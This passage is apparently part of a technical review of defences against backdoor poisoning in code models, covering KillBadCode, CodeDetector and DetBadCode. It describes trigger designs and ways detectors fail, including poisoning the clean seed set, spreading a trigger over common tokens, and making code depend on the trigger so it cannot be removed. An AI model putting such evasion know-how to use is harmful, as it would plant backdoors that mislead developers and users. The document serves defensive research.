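On the code-repair data, Sun and colleagues varied the size of the seed set, the clean code that trains the reference model, from 200 to 4,000 snippets. As it grew, recall rose and the FPR fell, but neither changed much beyond 2,000 snippets. The choice of snippets mattered little. With three random seed sets, recall was always 100%, and for the trigger whose FPR varied most, the FPR ranged from 3.77% to 4.21%.

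A small seed set may even help, because a rare token such as `rb` is less likely to occur in it. A training set of millions of files would contain legitimate uses of the suffix. Part of the 4-gram model's advantage over CodeLlama could therefore come from being trained on so little code.

The defender may not have clean code from the same source as the suspect dataset, so Sun and colleagues also tested clean code from a different source. They screened poisoned Java data from BigCloneBench using two seed sets. The FPR was 2.50% with clean code from BigCloneBench itself and 3.81% with Java code from CodeSearchNet, which shares no snippets with BigCloneBench. Recall was 100% with both. In a dataset of about 90,000 samples, the defender would lose roughly 1,200 more clean samples by using CodeSearchNet.

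(The paper says this test used the mixed suffixes. However, 2.50% is the main result for the fixed suffix on this dataset, and the figure for mixed suffixes is 11.98%, so the description is probably wrong.)

The match with the main result also suggests that the main tests used seed code from the same dataset as the suspect code, which is the easier case. The evidence for using a different source comes from one trigger and two datasets of open-source Java, so it doesn't cover a defender who has only old code or code from a very different kind of software. Sun and colleagues took their clean snippets from CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of benchmarks, so generating them with a code model remains untested.

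### When the clean code is poisoned

The collapse in recall when the seed set contains the trigger comes from a test on the code-repair data, in which Yuan and colleagues added the fixed suffix to part of the seed set:

| Share of the seed set poisoned | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.21% |

In a seed set of 2,000 snippets, 0.5% is just ten snippets. They can do so much damage because the trigger only has to become about as predictable as an average token.

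In the earlier function of 101 tokens, with a cross-entropy of 4 bits per token, deleting the suffix lowered the total by 14 bits and gave a score of 0.10. For example, the suffix might follow the name `path` and contribute 13 bits, and the bracket after it might contribute 3. Without the suffix, the bracket would come directly after `path` and contribute 2 bits, so the deletion lowers the total by $13+3-2=14$ bits.

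Now suppose `path` occurs 20 times in the seed set, twice with the suffix. With a discount of 0.75, the main term of Kneser–Ney smoothing gives the suffix a probability of $(2-0.75)/20=1/16$ after `path`, or 4 bits. A bracket also often follows the suffix in the seed set, so the bracket now contributes 1 bit. Deleting the suffix reduces the total by only $4+1-2=3$ bits. The tokens in this function average about 3.9 bits each, so the score is $(3-3.9)/100$, or about −0.009. KillBadCode ignores negative scores, so the trigger adds nothing to its total.

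In this example, the seed set happens to contain the suffix after the right name. Ten examples can't cover every name in ordinary code, so some suffixes would remain surprising. But the Bugs2Fix data in this test has placeholders such as `VAR_1` in place of the original names, so the suffix appears repeatedly in nearly the same context. That may have made the collapse more complete than it would be on code with its original names.

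The failure is also hard to notice. With 0.5% of the seed set poisoned, KillBadCode would have discarded only about 40 of the 46,680 samples, and a defender could easily conclude from so few deletions that the dataset was nearly clean.

These results rule out drawing the seed set at random from the suspect data. If 1% of that data is poisoned, 2,000 random snippets will contain about 20 poisoned ones. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they will contain two on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 14%.

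The danger is smaller when the seed set comes from a separate source, because the model learns to predict only the triggers in its training data. An attacker would have to get the same trigger into both sources, which is harder than poisoning one dataset but possible for someone who publishes doctored copies of benchmarks. Large pre-trained models carry a similar risk because they were trained on the kind of public repositories where attackers can publish code, and that risk is harder to check. None of these studies measured how much poisoned code it would take for a model like CodeLlama to learn to predict a trigger.

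### Protecting the seed set

Yuan and colleagues suggest three safeguards, which they describe as practical measures without a theoretical guarantee. They report no experiments on any of them.

They first advise taking seed code from well-known benchmarks such as CodeXGLUE, and checking it by hand or filtering out snippets with unusual perplexity. A trusted source helps if the defender obtains the original files rather than a doctored copy. Checking by hand is weak against suffixes. If 10 of 2,000 snippets were poisoned, a reviewer who read 100 snippets and did as well as the students in the BadCode study, who found 10 out of 25, would have about an 18% chance of finding any poisoned ones. Filtering by perplexity is circular, because it already requires a clean reference model.

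Another option is to split the seed set into several parts, train a separate model on each, and compare the tokens they flag. Yuan and colleagues propose excluding any part whose list differs from the others. This works if the poison is confined to one part, but it can fail if the poison is spread out. Suppose ten poisoned snippets fall at random into five parts, and one is enough to spoil a part (nobody has tested this assumption). There is then about a 52% chance that all five parts are spoiled, in which case no model flags the trigger and comparing the lists doesn't reveal the poison. If exactly one part is clean, only its model flags `rb`, and the rule would exclude that part. It would be safer to investigate any token that appears on only some of the lists.

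The last suggestion is to start with a small pool of verified code, use it to screen the suspect data, and gradually add samples that the detector repeatedly classifies as clean. This reduces how much code people have to check. However, the small seed set lowers recall in the first rounds, and any poisoned sample that passes the screening joins the pool. The trigger is then more predictable to the next model, so more poisoned samples can pass.

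The 4-gram model is fast enough that a defender could screen the dataset once with each of two or three seed sets from unrelated sources, then examine every token that one run flags and another misses. Each run would take about 20 minutes for a dataset like Devign. The CodeSearchNet result suggests that using a different source need not reduce accuracy much. This check would still miss a trigger that the attacker had planted in all the sources.

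## Judging tokens by their effect on a trained model: CodeDetector

CodeDetector, which Li and colleagues published together with the CodePoisoner attacks, trains a model on the suspect data and looks for tokens that sway the model's output, rather than using perplexity. This can expose even a trigger that looks like ordinary code, because the attack only works if the trigger changes what the model does. CodeDetector also needs no clean seed set, so it avoids KillBadCode's most fragile assumption. Li and colleagues report a recall of 100% for most triggers, but the KillBadCode paper reports a recall close to 0% for CodeDetector.

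### Integrated gradients

CodeDetector finds influential tokens with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares an input $x$ with a neutral baseline input $x'$ and divides the difference in the model's output among the parts of the input. For text, the baseline can be an input whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) are all zero. The score of the $i$-th number in the input is

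$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of "non-defective". The derivative inside the integral is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. The formula averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies the average by the difference between $x_i$ and $x_i'$. A token's embedding contains many numbers, and the token's score is the sum of their scores.

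The gradient at the input alone would be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, as if $x$ had no influence, although $x$ is the only input. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients at points between 0 and the input. At $x=0.25$, $0.75$, $1.25$ and $1.75$ the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. The same problem can arise in a backdoored model. If the model's confidence in its answer is already near its maximum when the trigger is present, a slight change to the trigger makes almost no difference.

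The scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but how the method divides that difference is partly a matter of choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the axioms used to justify integrated gradients single it out only within a class of methods chosen in advance.

In another toy model, a backdoor fires only if two tokens are both present, so $F=x_1x_2$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which averages 1/2. So each token scores 1/2, but inserting either one alone leaves the output at 0. With 14 tokens instead of two, each scores 1/14, and inserting any one alone still leaves the output at 0.

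### The two steps

Li and colleagues first train a common type of model, such as a transformer, on the suspect dataset. They compute integrated gradients for every sample, normalize the scores, and collect all tokens that score above 0.5. Many of these tokens will be harmless. A good defect detector, for instance, should react strongly to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in its destination.

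CodeDetector then searches the important tokens for triggers. It measures the model's performance $p$ on a test set, inserts one important token $w_i$ into every test sample, and measures the performance $p_i$ again. It treats the token as a trigger if

$$\frac{p-p_i}{p}\ge 0.3$$

and discards every training sample that contains it. If no token reaches the threshold, CodeDetector reports that the dataset is clean, whereas KillBadCode always returns ten suspects. Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on validation data. F1 peaked at 0.3.

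The rule suits some tasks better than others. In clone detection, CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.909 after training on data with renamed identifiers, so a token counts as a trigger if it lowers F1 to 0.636 or less. A working trigger makes the model label every pair "non-clone", so F1 falls to 0.

In defect detection, the same rule can miss even a trigger that makes the model answer "non-defective" every time. CodeBERT's accuracy with renamed identifiers was 62.79%, so a relative fall of 0.3 would bring it to about 44%. But with this trigger, the model is still right about every function that really is non-defective. If those make up half the test set, accuracy falls only to 50%, a relative fall of about 0.2. Measuring accuracy on the defective functions alone would solve this, because the trigger would bring it down to 0.

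Code repair has the opposite problem, because a repair model copies most of its input and may copy a harmless inserted token too. The output then no longer exactly matches the correct program. Li and colleagues report one set of detection results without saying which task it comes from, so it's unclear how much either problem affected the results.

The description of CodeDetector also doesn't specify how to normalize the scores, which strongly affects how many tokens pass the cut-off of 0.5. If the scores in a sample are positive and add up to 1, at most one token can pass. If the detector divides by the highest score instead, at least one token passes in every sample, including clean ones. In the toy model with 14 tokens, the first method would select none and the second would select all 14.

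### A natural name that controls the output

Li and colleagues illustrate CodeDetector's advantage over perplexity with `ParseFunction`, the replaced method name that ONION missed. CodeDetector gave it a high score because the repair model's output depended on it.

A programmer could easily have chosen this name, which consists of two common words and stands where a method name belongs. A language model trained on clean code should therefore not assign it an unusually low probability, and a better language model would probably assign it a higher one. But the poisoned samples train the repair model to write the attacker's program whenever the name appears. That link exists only in a model trained on the poisoned data, so a reference model trained on clean code can't reveal it.

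The signal also depends less directly on how often the trigger occurs than KillBadCode's totals do. CodeDetector needs only enough poisoned samples for the model to learn the backdoor, and with fewer the attack fails anyway. In principle, this should help against attacks that use very few poisoned samples, like the one by Lee and colleagues. But Li and colleagues measured detection only at a poisoning rate of 2%, so the advantage at lower rates is untested.

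### The original results

At that rate, CodeDetector found every poisoned sample for four of the five kinds of trigger. For the fifth, in which a language model wrote a different trigger for each sample, recall was 40.8%. The false positive rates (FPRs) below are calculated from the published precision and recall, with the same formula as for ONION.

| Trigger | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) |
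|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string such as "cf" | 99.5% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Identifier renaming | 89.4% | 100% | 0.24% |
| Constant unfolding | 86.6% | 100% | 0.32% |
| Dead code | 73.5% | 100% | 0.74% |

On the same data, ONION wrongly flagged about half of the clean samples. KillBadCode's false positive rates for renamed identifiers ranged from 3.77% to 23.43% in tests with 1% poison. If these figures for CodeDetector are right, it loses far less clean code than ONION or KillBadCode.

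CodeDetector's precision falls when a trigger consists of several tokens. For example, the line `int testo_init = 0` becomes the tokens `int`, `testo`, `init`, `=` and `0`. CodeDetector cannot reconstruct the whole line, but it identifies `testo` and `init` as triggers. Removing samples that contain these tokens eliminates every poisoned sample, but also some clean ones.

Two of the precision figures are hard to reconcile with other details. In a separate check, Li and colleagues found the rare-string trigger in nearly 3% of clean snippets. If CodeDetector discarded every sample with that string, its precision at 2% poison would be about 43%, not the reported 99.5%. Perhaps the check counted any name containing the letters "cf", such as `cfg`, while CodeDetector matched `cf` only as a separate token.

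The figure for constant unfolding is odder. Splitting `(4+6)*2` gives only digits, brackets and arithmetic signs, and each of these surely appears in far more than 0.32% of clean functions. CodeDetector must have flagged something rarer, such as a longer piece of the expression, but the paper doesn't list the tokens. The result would be valuable if correct, because the KillBadCode and DetBadCode papers didn't test constant unfolding.

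### A trigger that no single token sets off

In the KillBadCode paper, Sun and colleagues argue that CodeDetector works for simple triggers but fails when a trigger consists of many ordinary tokens. They trained CodeBERT on clone-detection data poisoned with the statement `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")`. They then inserted the statement's tokens into clean test data, one at a time, and measured F1:

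| Inserted into the test data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.22% |
| `sin` | 97.19% |
| `Math` | 97.43% |
| `Exception` | 97.51% |
| `if` | 97.91% |
| `throw` | 98.27% |
| `0.52` | 98.36% |
| The whole statement | 0% |

The whole statement disabled the model completely. The most harmful single token, `sin`, lowered F1 by only about 1%, far below the 30% threshold, and a few tokens raised it slightly. Sun and colleagues also tried other thresholds, with little success. To catch `sin`, the threshold would have to be about 1%, and many harmless tokens could easily cause a change that small.

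The model behaved much like the toy model in which every token must be present. CodePoisoner's dead code is different because it contains a made-up name. Suppose 100 poisoned samples all contain `testo`, which occurs nowhere else. Every sample with `testo` then has the attacker's label, and the model can learn the backdoor from that token alone. If `throw` occurs in the same 100 samples and in 2,000 clean ones, fewer than 5% of the samples with `throw` are poisoned. `throw` alone therefore predicts the attacker's label poorly, and the model has to learn a combination of tokens.

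This difference can explain why Li and colleagues found all the samples with dead code while Sun and colleagues expect CodeDetector to miss them. It doesn't fully explain `sin`, which ought to be rare in ordinary Java code. But a network can learn any combination of features that predicts the label and doesn't have to rely on the rarest one, so a distinctive token makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it.

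The experiment also suggests a remedy, inserting whole statements instead of single tokens, though neither group reports trying it. A parser could extract each statement that contains several important tokens, and CodeDetector could test the statement as a unit. The last row of the table shows how strong the signal would be.

### The failed reproduction

Sun and colleagues also tried to reproduce CodeDetector. They say its code was not open-source, so they wrote their own version from the paper's description. When it performed badly, they emailed the original authors for help and received no reply. They left the results out of their own paper and put them in their online repository. Li and colleagues, however, describe CodeDetector as open-source and give the address of a public repository. Both statements could be true if that public repository didn't contain usable code when Sun and colleagues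 looked.

In the later DetBadCode paper, Yuan and colleagues report that CodeDetector had a recall of 0% in defect detection, clone detection and code search, and between 0% and 3.33% in code repair. The tests included the suffix `rb`, even though the paper says that CodeDetector can detect a single-token trigger. The tests also included CodePoisoner's renamed identifiers, for which Li and colleagues report a recall of 100%.

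Much of this failure is predictable from the published rule. In defect detection, probably no trigger can reach the threshold of 0.3 if the detector uses overall accuracy. Li and colleagues never applied CodeDetector to code search, and the rule fits that task badly. The backdoor affects only queries that contain the target word, and inserting the trigger into every snippet gives all the snippets the same advantage, so their ranking may hardly change. Dead code made of common tokens should escape detection in the other two tasks as well, for the reason Sun and colleagues give.

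That leaves suffixes and renamed identifiers in clone detection and code repair, where one token or a few distinctive ones should be enough to trigger the backdoor. The lower poisoning rate (1% instead of 2%) can't be the cause, because the attacks on these models still succeeded 100% or nearly 100% of the time.

A difference in implementation is more likely. Li and colleagues don't specify the normalization, the baseline input, or where in a sample to insert a token. The position could matter a lot for a suffix, because CodeBERT's tokenizer treats letters that follow a space differently from the same letters inside a name. Inserting `rb` as a separate word may therefore test a different token from the `rb` in `buf_rb`, and a model that learned the backdoor from suffixes might not react to the separate word.

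The reported figures may also be wrong. For code search, Yuan and colleagues say that CodeDetector's FPR ranged from 1.11% to 20.31%, which are exactly KillBadCode's lowest and highest FPRs on that task. The top of CodeDetector's reported range for defect detection, 23.43%, is also a KillBadCode result. For code repair, CodeDetector's reported recall range and FPR of about 3% match the results for spectral signatures. Some of the numbers seem to have come from the wrong columns of a table.

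A high FPR with no recall is also suspicious. As with ONION, if ordinary tokens get 20% of the clean samples flagged, they should get roughly 20% of the poisoned samples flagged too. Recall would be exactly 0% only if none of the flagged tokens appeared in any poisoned sample.

The single-token experiment is therefore much better evidence against CodeDetector than the reproduction. We can predict from it which specific triggers the method will miss, and the toy model shows why. The claim that CodeDetector fails on everything needs a new test with working code, preferably on clone detection, where the 0.3 rule makes the most sense. The original results need the same test because no other group has confirmed them.

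### What it costs to train on the poison first

Li and colleagues report that CodeDetector took 1 hour and 8 minutes to check the 46,680 code-repair samples, about a quarter of ONION's time. This probably leaves out the training of the model. Yuan and colleagues give the times they needed to train CodeBERT on poisoned data for two other detectors, which can be set against complete runs of KillBadCode:

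| Task | Training CodeBERT on the suspect data | Complete run of KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 33 min | 20 min |
| Clone detection | 4 h 24 min | 21 min |
| Code search | 6 h 53 min | 43 min |
| Code repair | 24 h 20 min | 5 min |

A smaller model would train faster, but CodeDetector also has to compute the attributions and test the candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. Testing could take even longer, since every important token requires a new pass over the test set. With 100 candidates and the 5,835 test samples for code repair, the model would have to generate 583,500 repairs. Finishing within 68 minutes would require about 143 repairs per second, even with no time spent on the attributions. Li and colleagues must have had few candidates, very fast hardware or a smaller test set. A few hundred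 test samples might be enough in practice, because a relative fall of 30% is easy to detect.

If the dataset turns out to be clean, the defender can keep the model from the first training run. Otherwise, they have to delete the suspect samples and train again.

CodeDetector should tolerate some poison in its reference data, whereas KillBadCode failed when 0.5% of its seed set contained the trigger. CodeDetector uses a labelled test set, and if 0.5% of that set is poisoned, inserting the trigger still changes the model's answers on the other 99.5%. A defender who has no code known to be clean could therefore still use CodeDetector.

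The two methods could also be combined by running CodeDetector's insertion test on just the ten tokens that KillBadCode flags, which on Devign would need only 27,320 predictions. A large fall in performance would confirm that a token is a trigger. The test couldn't rule a token out, though, because `sin` and `Exception` belong to a working backdoor and would cause only a small fall.

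## Deciding what to delete, and the cost in clean code

Once a detector lists suspect tokens, the defender must decide which samples to delete. KillBadCode deletes every sample that contains a suspect token. In the published tests, this removed the poisoned samples but also up to a quarter of the clean code. DetBadCode adds two filters that reduce the amount of clean code deleted, but they rely on assumptions about labels and names that clean data can also break.

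### What a false positive rate means when poison is rare

At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 219 of Devign's 21,854 training functions are poisoned and 21,635 are clean. With the fixed suffix `rb`, KillBadCode would flag all 219 poisoned functions and about 824 clean ones, so its precision would be only about 21%. The table gives the same calculation for the other triggers, along with the precision that Sun and colleagues published.

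| Trigger | FPR | Clean functions flagged | Precision at 1% poison | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suffix | 3.81% | 824 | 21% | 96.42% |
| Mixed suffixes | 5.18% | 1,121 | 16% | 95.08% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 656 | 25% | 95.02% |
| Grammar-based dead code | 14.88% | 3,219 | 6% | 85.12% |
| Renamed identifier | 23.43% | 5,069 | 4% | 77.56% |

The published values again point to a half-poisoned test set, and for the mixed suffixes the match is exact, since 100/(100 + 5.18) is 95.08%. (The 85.12% for grammar-based dead code looks like a slip, because it equals 100% minus the FPR.)

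Precision on half-poisoned data can make a useless detector look passable. A detector that flags everything has 50% precision on such data, but 1% at the stated poisoning rate. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes an example, a CodeBERT classifier trained on half-poisoned data to recognise poisoned code. Thresholds that raised its recall also made it flag more harmless code, up to an FPR of 100%.

A more useful figure for planning is the number of clean samples lost for each poisoned one found. With a poisoning rate of $\pi$, it is

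$$\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{recall}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At 1% poison and full recall, this means deleting 3.8 clean functions for every poisoned one with the fixed suffix, and 23 with renamed identifiers. At 0.1%, the rate Lee and colleagues used, the same FPRs would mean deleting 38 and 234. The total number of deletions hardly changes, because nearly all the deleted functions are clean in either case.

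### When the loss matters

For renamed identifiers, KillBadCode would leave 16,566 of Devign's 21,854 training functions, yet CodeBERT's accuracy after cleaning was less than one percentage point lower. That difference is too small to measure reliably, because with 2,732 test functions, an accuracy of about 62% has a standard error of 0.9 points from sampling alone. The changes in accuracy also don't follow the number of deletions. Accuracy fell by 1 point with the mixed suffixes, where the false positive rate was 5.18%, and rose by 0.7 points with fixed dead code.

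In their study of natural backdoors, Chen and colleagues ran KillBadCode on unpoisoned training data, so every deletion was a false alarm. CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection rose from 61.3% to 64.6%. Of two other pre-trained code models, CodeT5 rose from 60.4% to 65.5% and UniXcoder fell from 65.6% to 64.9%. Deleting good data shouldn't improve a model by 5 points, so the variation between training runs is probably larger than any harm from the deletions. Losses were all below 1 point in code search and on the BLEU score for code summarization. UniXcoder lost 2.2 points on METEOR, a summarization score that gives more weight to meaning than BLEU does.

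However, average scores can hide a concentrated loss, because KillBadCode selects samples to delete by token. Suppose 40 training functions call a certain encryption library, and one token in the library's name is on the suspect list. KillBadCode deletes all 40. If five functions in the test set use the same library and the model now gets all five wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.18 points. A team that bought the model to check encryption code would notice the loss much sooner than someone looking only at the benchmark score.

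Deleting some clean code along with the poisoned samples seems tolerable when the dataset is large and repetitive, replacement code is easy to get, and a backdoor would do serious damage. Public benchmarks for defect detection probably meet these conditions. The loss is harder to accept when experts labelled every sample by hand or when the dataset exists to cover rare cases.

Reviewing the flagged samples by hand before deleting them would also take time. At two minutes per function, the 1,043 functions flagged for the fixed suffix would take about 35 hours, and the 5,288 flagged for renamed identifiers about 176. Most of them would be clean, with only one in 24 poisoned in the second case.

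### Clean code that looks surprising

Most of these false alarms come from ordinary code that the reference model has rarely seen. In Sun and colleagues' n-gram ranking, the tokens below `rb` include `Float`, `Time`, `Int` and `Buffer`, which are mostly pieces of type names and library calls. A small seed set covers few libraries, so a legitimate but rare function can be as hard to predict as a trigger. Names that programmers invent for one project can also be hard to predict.

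*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured perplexity with 18 language models and found that it also varied by programming language. It compared the languages' ranks within each model because raw perplexities from different models aren't comparable. A defender whose dataset mixes languages should therefore use a separate reference model for each language, and shouldn't carry a threshold over from one model to another.

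Ranking whole samples by perplexity mostly selects harmless code of this kind. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested such a ranking with a clean version of CodeGen, a code model with 350 million parameters. The attack had poisoned 2% of the samples, many of them hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Deleting the 2% with the highest perplexity removed at most 3.18% of the poisoned samples, so about 97% of the deleted samples were clean.

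In the small comparison by Sun and colleagues, dead code left behind by developers made functions look more predictable on average, unlike an attacker's dead code, so it may be less likely to cause false alarms. But KillBadCode adds up only the positive scores, so a few unusual leftovers, such as a forgotten debugging message, would still count in full.

Buggy code is another source of surprise, and there is much more evidence for it. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) covers ten open-source Java projects and 8,296 changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix". The researchers treated the lines that a fix deleted as buggy, and left out any change that deleted more than 30 lines. This gave 88,058 buggy lines to compare with 58 million unchanged ones. For each file, they trained an n-gram model on other files in the same project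 and added a cache of sequences from the file itself. They averaged the cross-entropy of the tokens on each line.

Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines, by 1.67 to 1.80 bits per token for fixes that deleted at most two lines and by 0.80 to 0.84 bits when larger fixes were included. Fixing a line usually lowered its cross-entropy. For example, a buggy line in the networking library Netty called `setSuccess` where similar code called `trySuccess`, and correcting it lowered the line's cross-entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

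The two groups of lines still overlap heavily. The larger gap has an effect size of 0.56 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random clean one about 65% of the time. For the smaller gap, with an effect size of 0.26, it would be about 57%.

Ray and colleagues also describe a bug that looked natural and correct code that looked suspicious. The bug came from a programmer who copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name, and it looked natural because the same line already existed elsewhere. The correct code was a call to a newly introduced logger. Declarations of packages, classes and methods generally scored high because they contain many new names, while the first lines of loops scored low. They therefore compared each line with others of the same grammatical type, which made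 the ranking better at finding bugs in nearly every project. A trigger detector could try the same correction, for example by comparing a name in a declaration only with other names in declarations.

These results suggest that filtering a defect dataset by surprise might remove defective functions first. This is an inference, because neither the KillBadCode nor the DetBadCode paper reports false alarms separately for each label. The effect could be small: if two lines of a 30-line function are 1.7 bits more surprising per token, the function's average rises by only about 0.11 bits. KillBadCode deletes functions that contain suspect tokens, so its bias depends on whether those tokens occur more often in defective code. A defender can easily check for this bias by counting the deletions under each label before training.

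### DetBadCode's label test

The first of DetBadCode's two filters uses the fact that a working trigger must occur together with the attacker's output. In defect detection, the poisoned functions all have the label 0, for "non-defective", so their trigger tokens should be more common under that label than under label 1. Yuan and colleagues drop a suspect token if its occurrences are spread fairly evenly across the labels.

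They measure the imbalance of a token $t$ with what they call the normalized frequency ratio:

$$\text{NFR}(t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid 0)}{P(t\mid 1)}$$

Here $P(t\mid 0)$ is the share of all tokens in samples with label 0 that are $t$. The ratio is 0 for a token that is equally common under both labels. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far two whole distributions differ:

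$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the token distributions under the two labels. Each token contributes one term, and common tokens get more weight. Finally, a token must have a Z-score of at least 3, meaning its imbalance is at least three standard deviations from the value expected under the test.

To show how the measures behave with invented counts, suppose each label has 2 million tokens and the attacker has added `rb` to 219 functions with label 0. The Z-score here compares a token's count under label 0 with an even split.

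| Token | Count under label 0 | Count under label 1 | NFR | KL term | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rb` | 229 | 10 | 3.13 | 0.00036 | 14.2 |
| `hex` | 33 | 27 | 0.20 | 0.000003 | 0.8 |
| `data` | 6,600 | 6,000 | 0.10 | 0.00031 | 5.3 |

The test does not flag `hex`, a harmless token. But `data` exceeds the threshold of 3 although it is only 10% more common under one label, because a slight imbalance becomes significant when a token occurs thousands of times. The KL term for `data` is nearly as large as the one for `rb`.

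The problem arises partly because a function that uses `data` once tends to use it several times, so occurrences within a function aren't independent. Counting functions rather than occurrences is safer. If `data` occurs in 1,300 functions with label 0 and 1,200 with label 1, its Z-score is 2, and the filter drops it.

The test can also miss a real trigger. Suppose one piece of a renamed variable, such as `ret`, occurs in 3,000 clean functions under each label. Adding 219 poisoned functions raises its Z-score to only 2.8. With 21 poisoned functions, as in the attack by Lee and colleagues, the test could miss even a rare suffix. If the suffix also occurred naturally 15 times under each label, its Z-score would be 2.9.

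Yuan and colleagues varied the threshold from 1 to 5. The false positive rate fell steadily as the threshold rose, but recall dropped significantly above 3, so they recommend 3.

Their pseudocode compares a single score with the threshold but doesn't specify what the score standardises, so the count-based version above is only one reading. In their own work, Chen and colleagues instead calculate the share of each token's occurrences that fall under the target label, then measure how many standard deviations that share lies above the average over the whole vocabulary.

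That version suits a rare target, such as descriptions containing the word "file", but would work badly with two balanced labels. The average share would be about 0.5 and no share can exceed 1, so a token could reach a Z-score of 3 only if the standard deviation were 1/6 or less. Tokens that occur only once have a share of 0 or 1, which pushes the standard deviation towards 0.5. Anyone who reimplements the filter should check that a planted trigger can reach the filter's threshold.

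### DetBadCode's removability check

The second filter examines each sample that still contains a suspect token. An attacker usually adds a trigger to code that already worked, so it should be possible to take the trigger out again without damage. DetBadCode treats a token as removable only if it meets three conditions:

- **Meaning.** Removing the token leaves the meaning of the code unchanged. For a name, DetBadCode computes CodeBERT vectors before and after the removal and compares their directions with cosine similarity. A very high similarity between `get_credential_rb` and `get_credential` suggests that `rb` adds nothing.
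- **Syntax.** The code still parses without the token.
- **Structure.** If the token belongs to a larger unit, such as a statement, the code still compiles when the whole unit is removed.

A compiler or interpreter can check the last two conditions. DetBadCode deletes the sample if any of its suspect tokens is removable.

This should save some of the clean code that KillBadCode deletes. The call `open(path, "rb")` contains the suspect token `rb` as a file mode string. Removing it would change what the call does, so the sample can stay. But in `buf_rb`, a C programmer may have used `rb` to mean "ring buffer". Removing `rb` leaves `buf`, which is still similar in meaning, so the filter would probably delete the sample as if it were poisoned.

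Statements raise the same difficulty. A program usually still compiles without its logging calls and debugging messages, as it does without an attacker's dead code, so the condition on meaning has to distinguish them. The paper's procedure for that condition compares names. Compilation is also harder to check for isolated functions, such as those in Devign, which use types defined elsewhere in their projects. A practical check would have to test whether removing the code causes new errors.

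Cosine similarity may also separate names poorly. When Chen and colleagues compared CodeBERT's internal representations of functions with and without planted triggers, the average similarity was at least 0.97 in every layer, even in a backdoored model. A trigger is only a small part of a whole function, so short names should differ more. But if most names in a comparison score close to 1, the result will depend heavily on where the defender sets the cut-off.

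Standard static analysis tools wouldn't replace this check. *Train in Vain*, which adds harmless-looking statements to code to discourage unauthorised training, applied 33 Java rules from the analysis tool CodeQL to 984 samples. It reported identical alerts for clean and poisoned code, with a single rule firing on 4.3% of each. Such rules look for programming mistakes, which well-formed poison doesn't have to contain.

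Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rules could let poisoned samples back in, and that an attacker who knows the rules could design a trigger to evade them. One way would be to make later code depend on the trigger, so that removing it breaks the program.

### How much clean code the filters save

Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on the three triggers that generally caused KillBadCode the most false alarms. Recall stayed at 100% on all four tasks. On Devign, the false positive rate fell from 14.88% to 2.04% for grammar-based dead code and from 23.43% to 14.41% for renamed identifiers. The running time rose from 20 to 25 minutes.

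At 1% poison, an FPR of 2.04% means losing about 441 clean functions instead of 3,219, and precision rises from 6% to 33%. For renamed identifiers, the loss falls from 5,069 functions to 3,118, and precision rises only from 4% to 7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. However, pieces such as `ret` and `test` occur in many legitimate names, and a programmer could often drop them without changing a name's meaning much, so neither filter can easily rule them out as triggers.

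The next table shows what each filter does alone. All the values are FPRs.

| Dataset and trigger | No filter | Removability check only | Label test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, mixed suffixes | 5.18% | 5.18% | 2.65% | 2.31% |
| Devign, grammar-based dead code | 14.88% | 12.31% | 7.77% | 2.04% |
| Devign, renamed identifiers | 23.43% | 21.79% | 17.79% | 14.41% |
| BigCloneBench, mixed suffixes | 11.98% | 11.98% | 3.27% | 3.27% |
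| BigCloneBench, grammar-based dead code | 12.39% | 11.07% | 5.82% | 4.52% |
| BigCloneBench, renamed identifiers | 15.58% | 14.53% | 12.34% | 11.34% |

The label test accounts for most of the improvement. (Part of the paper's text credits it with reductions of 17% and 7% on Devign, but in the table these belong to the removability check. The paper also gives the value of 2.31% as 2.13% in one place, and its text sometimes describes the mixed suffixes as the fixed suffix.)

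The removability check helps more after the label test has shortened the list of suspect tokens. For grammar-based dead code on Devign, it lowers the false positive rate by 2.6 percentage points on its own and by 5.7 points after the label test. This is probably because a single removable token is enough to keep a function flagged. Suppose each suspect token in a clean function has an independent 80% chance of looking removable. A function with three such tokens stays flagged with probability $1-0.2^3$, or 99%. If the label test has cleared two of the three, the probability falls to 80%.

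The gains were smaller in code search and code repair, where samples have no class labels for the first filter to compare. The average FPR over the three triggers fell from 8.79% to 6.46% in code search and from 2.63% to 1.97% in code repair. The FPR for mixed suffixes didn't change in either task.

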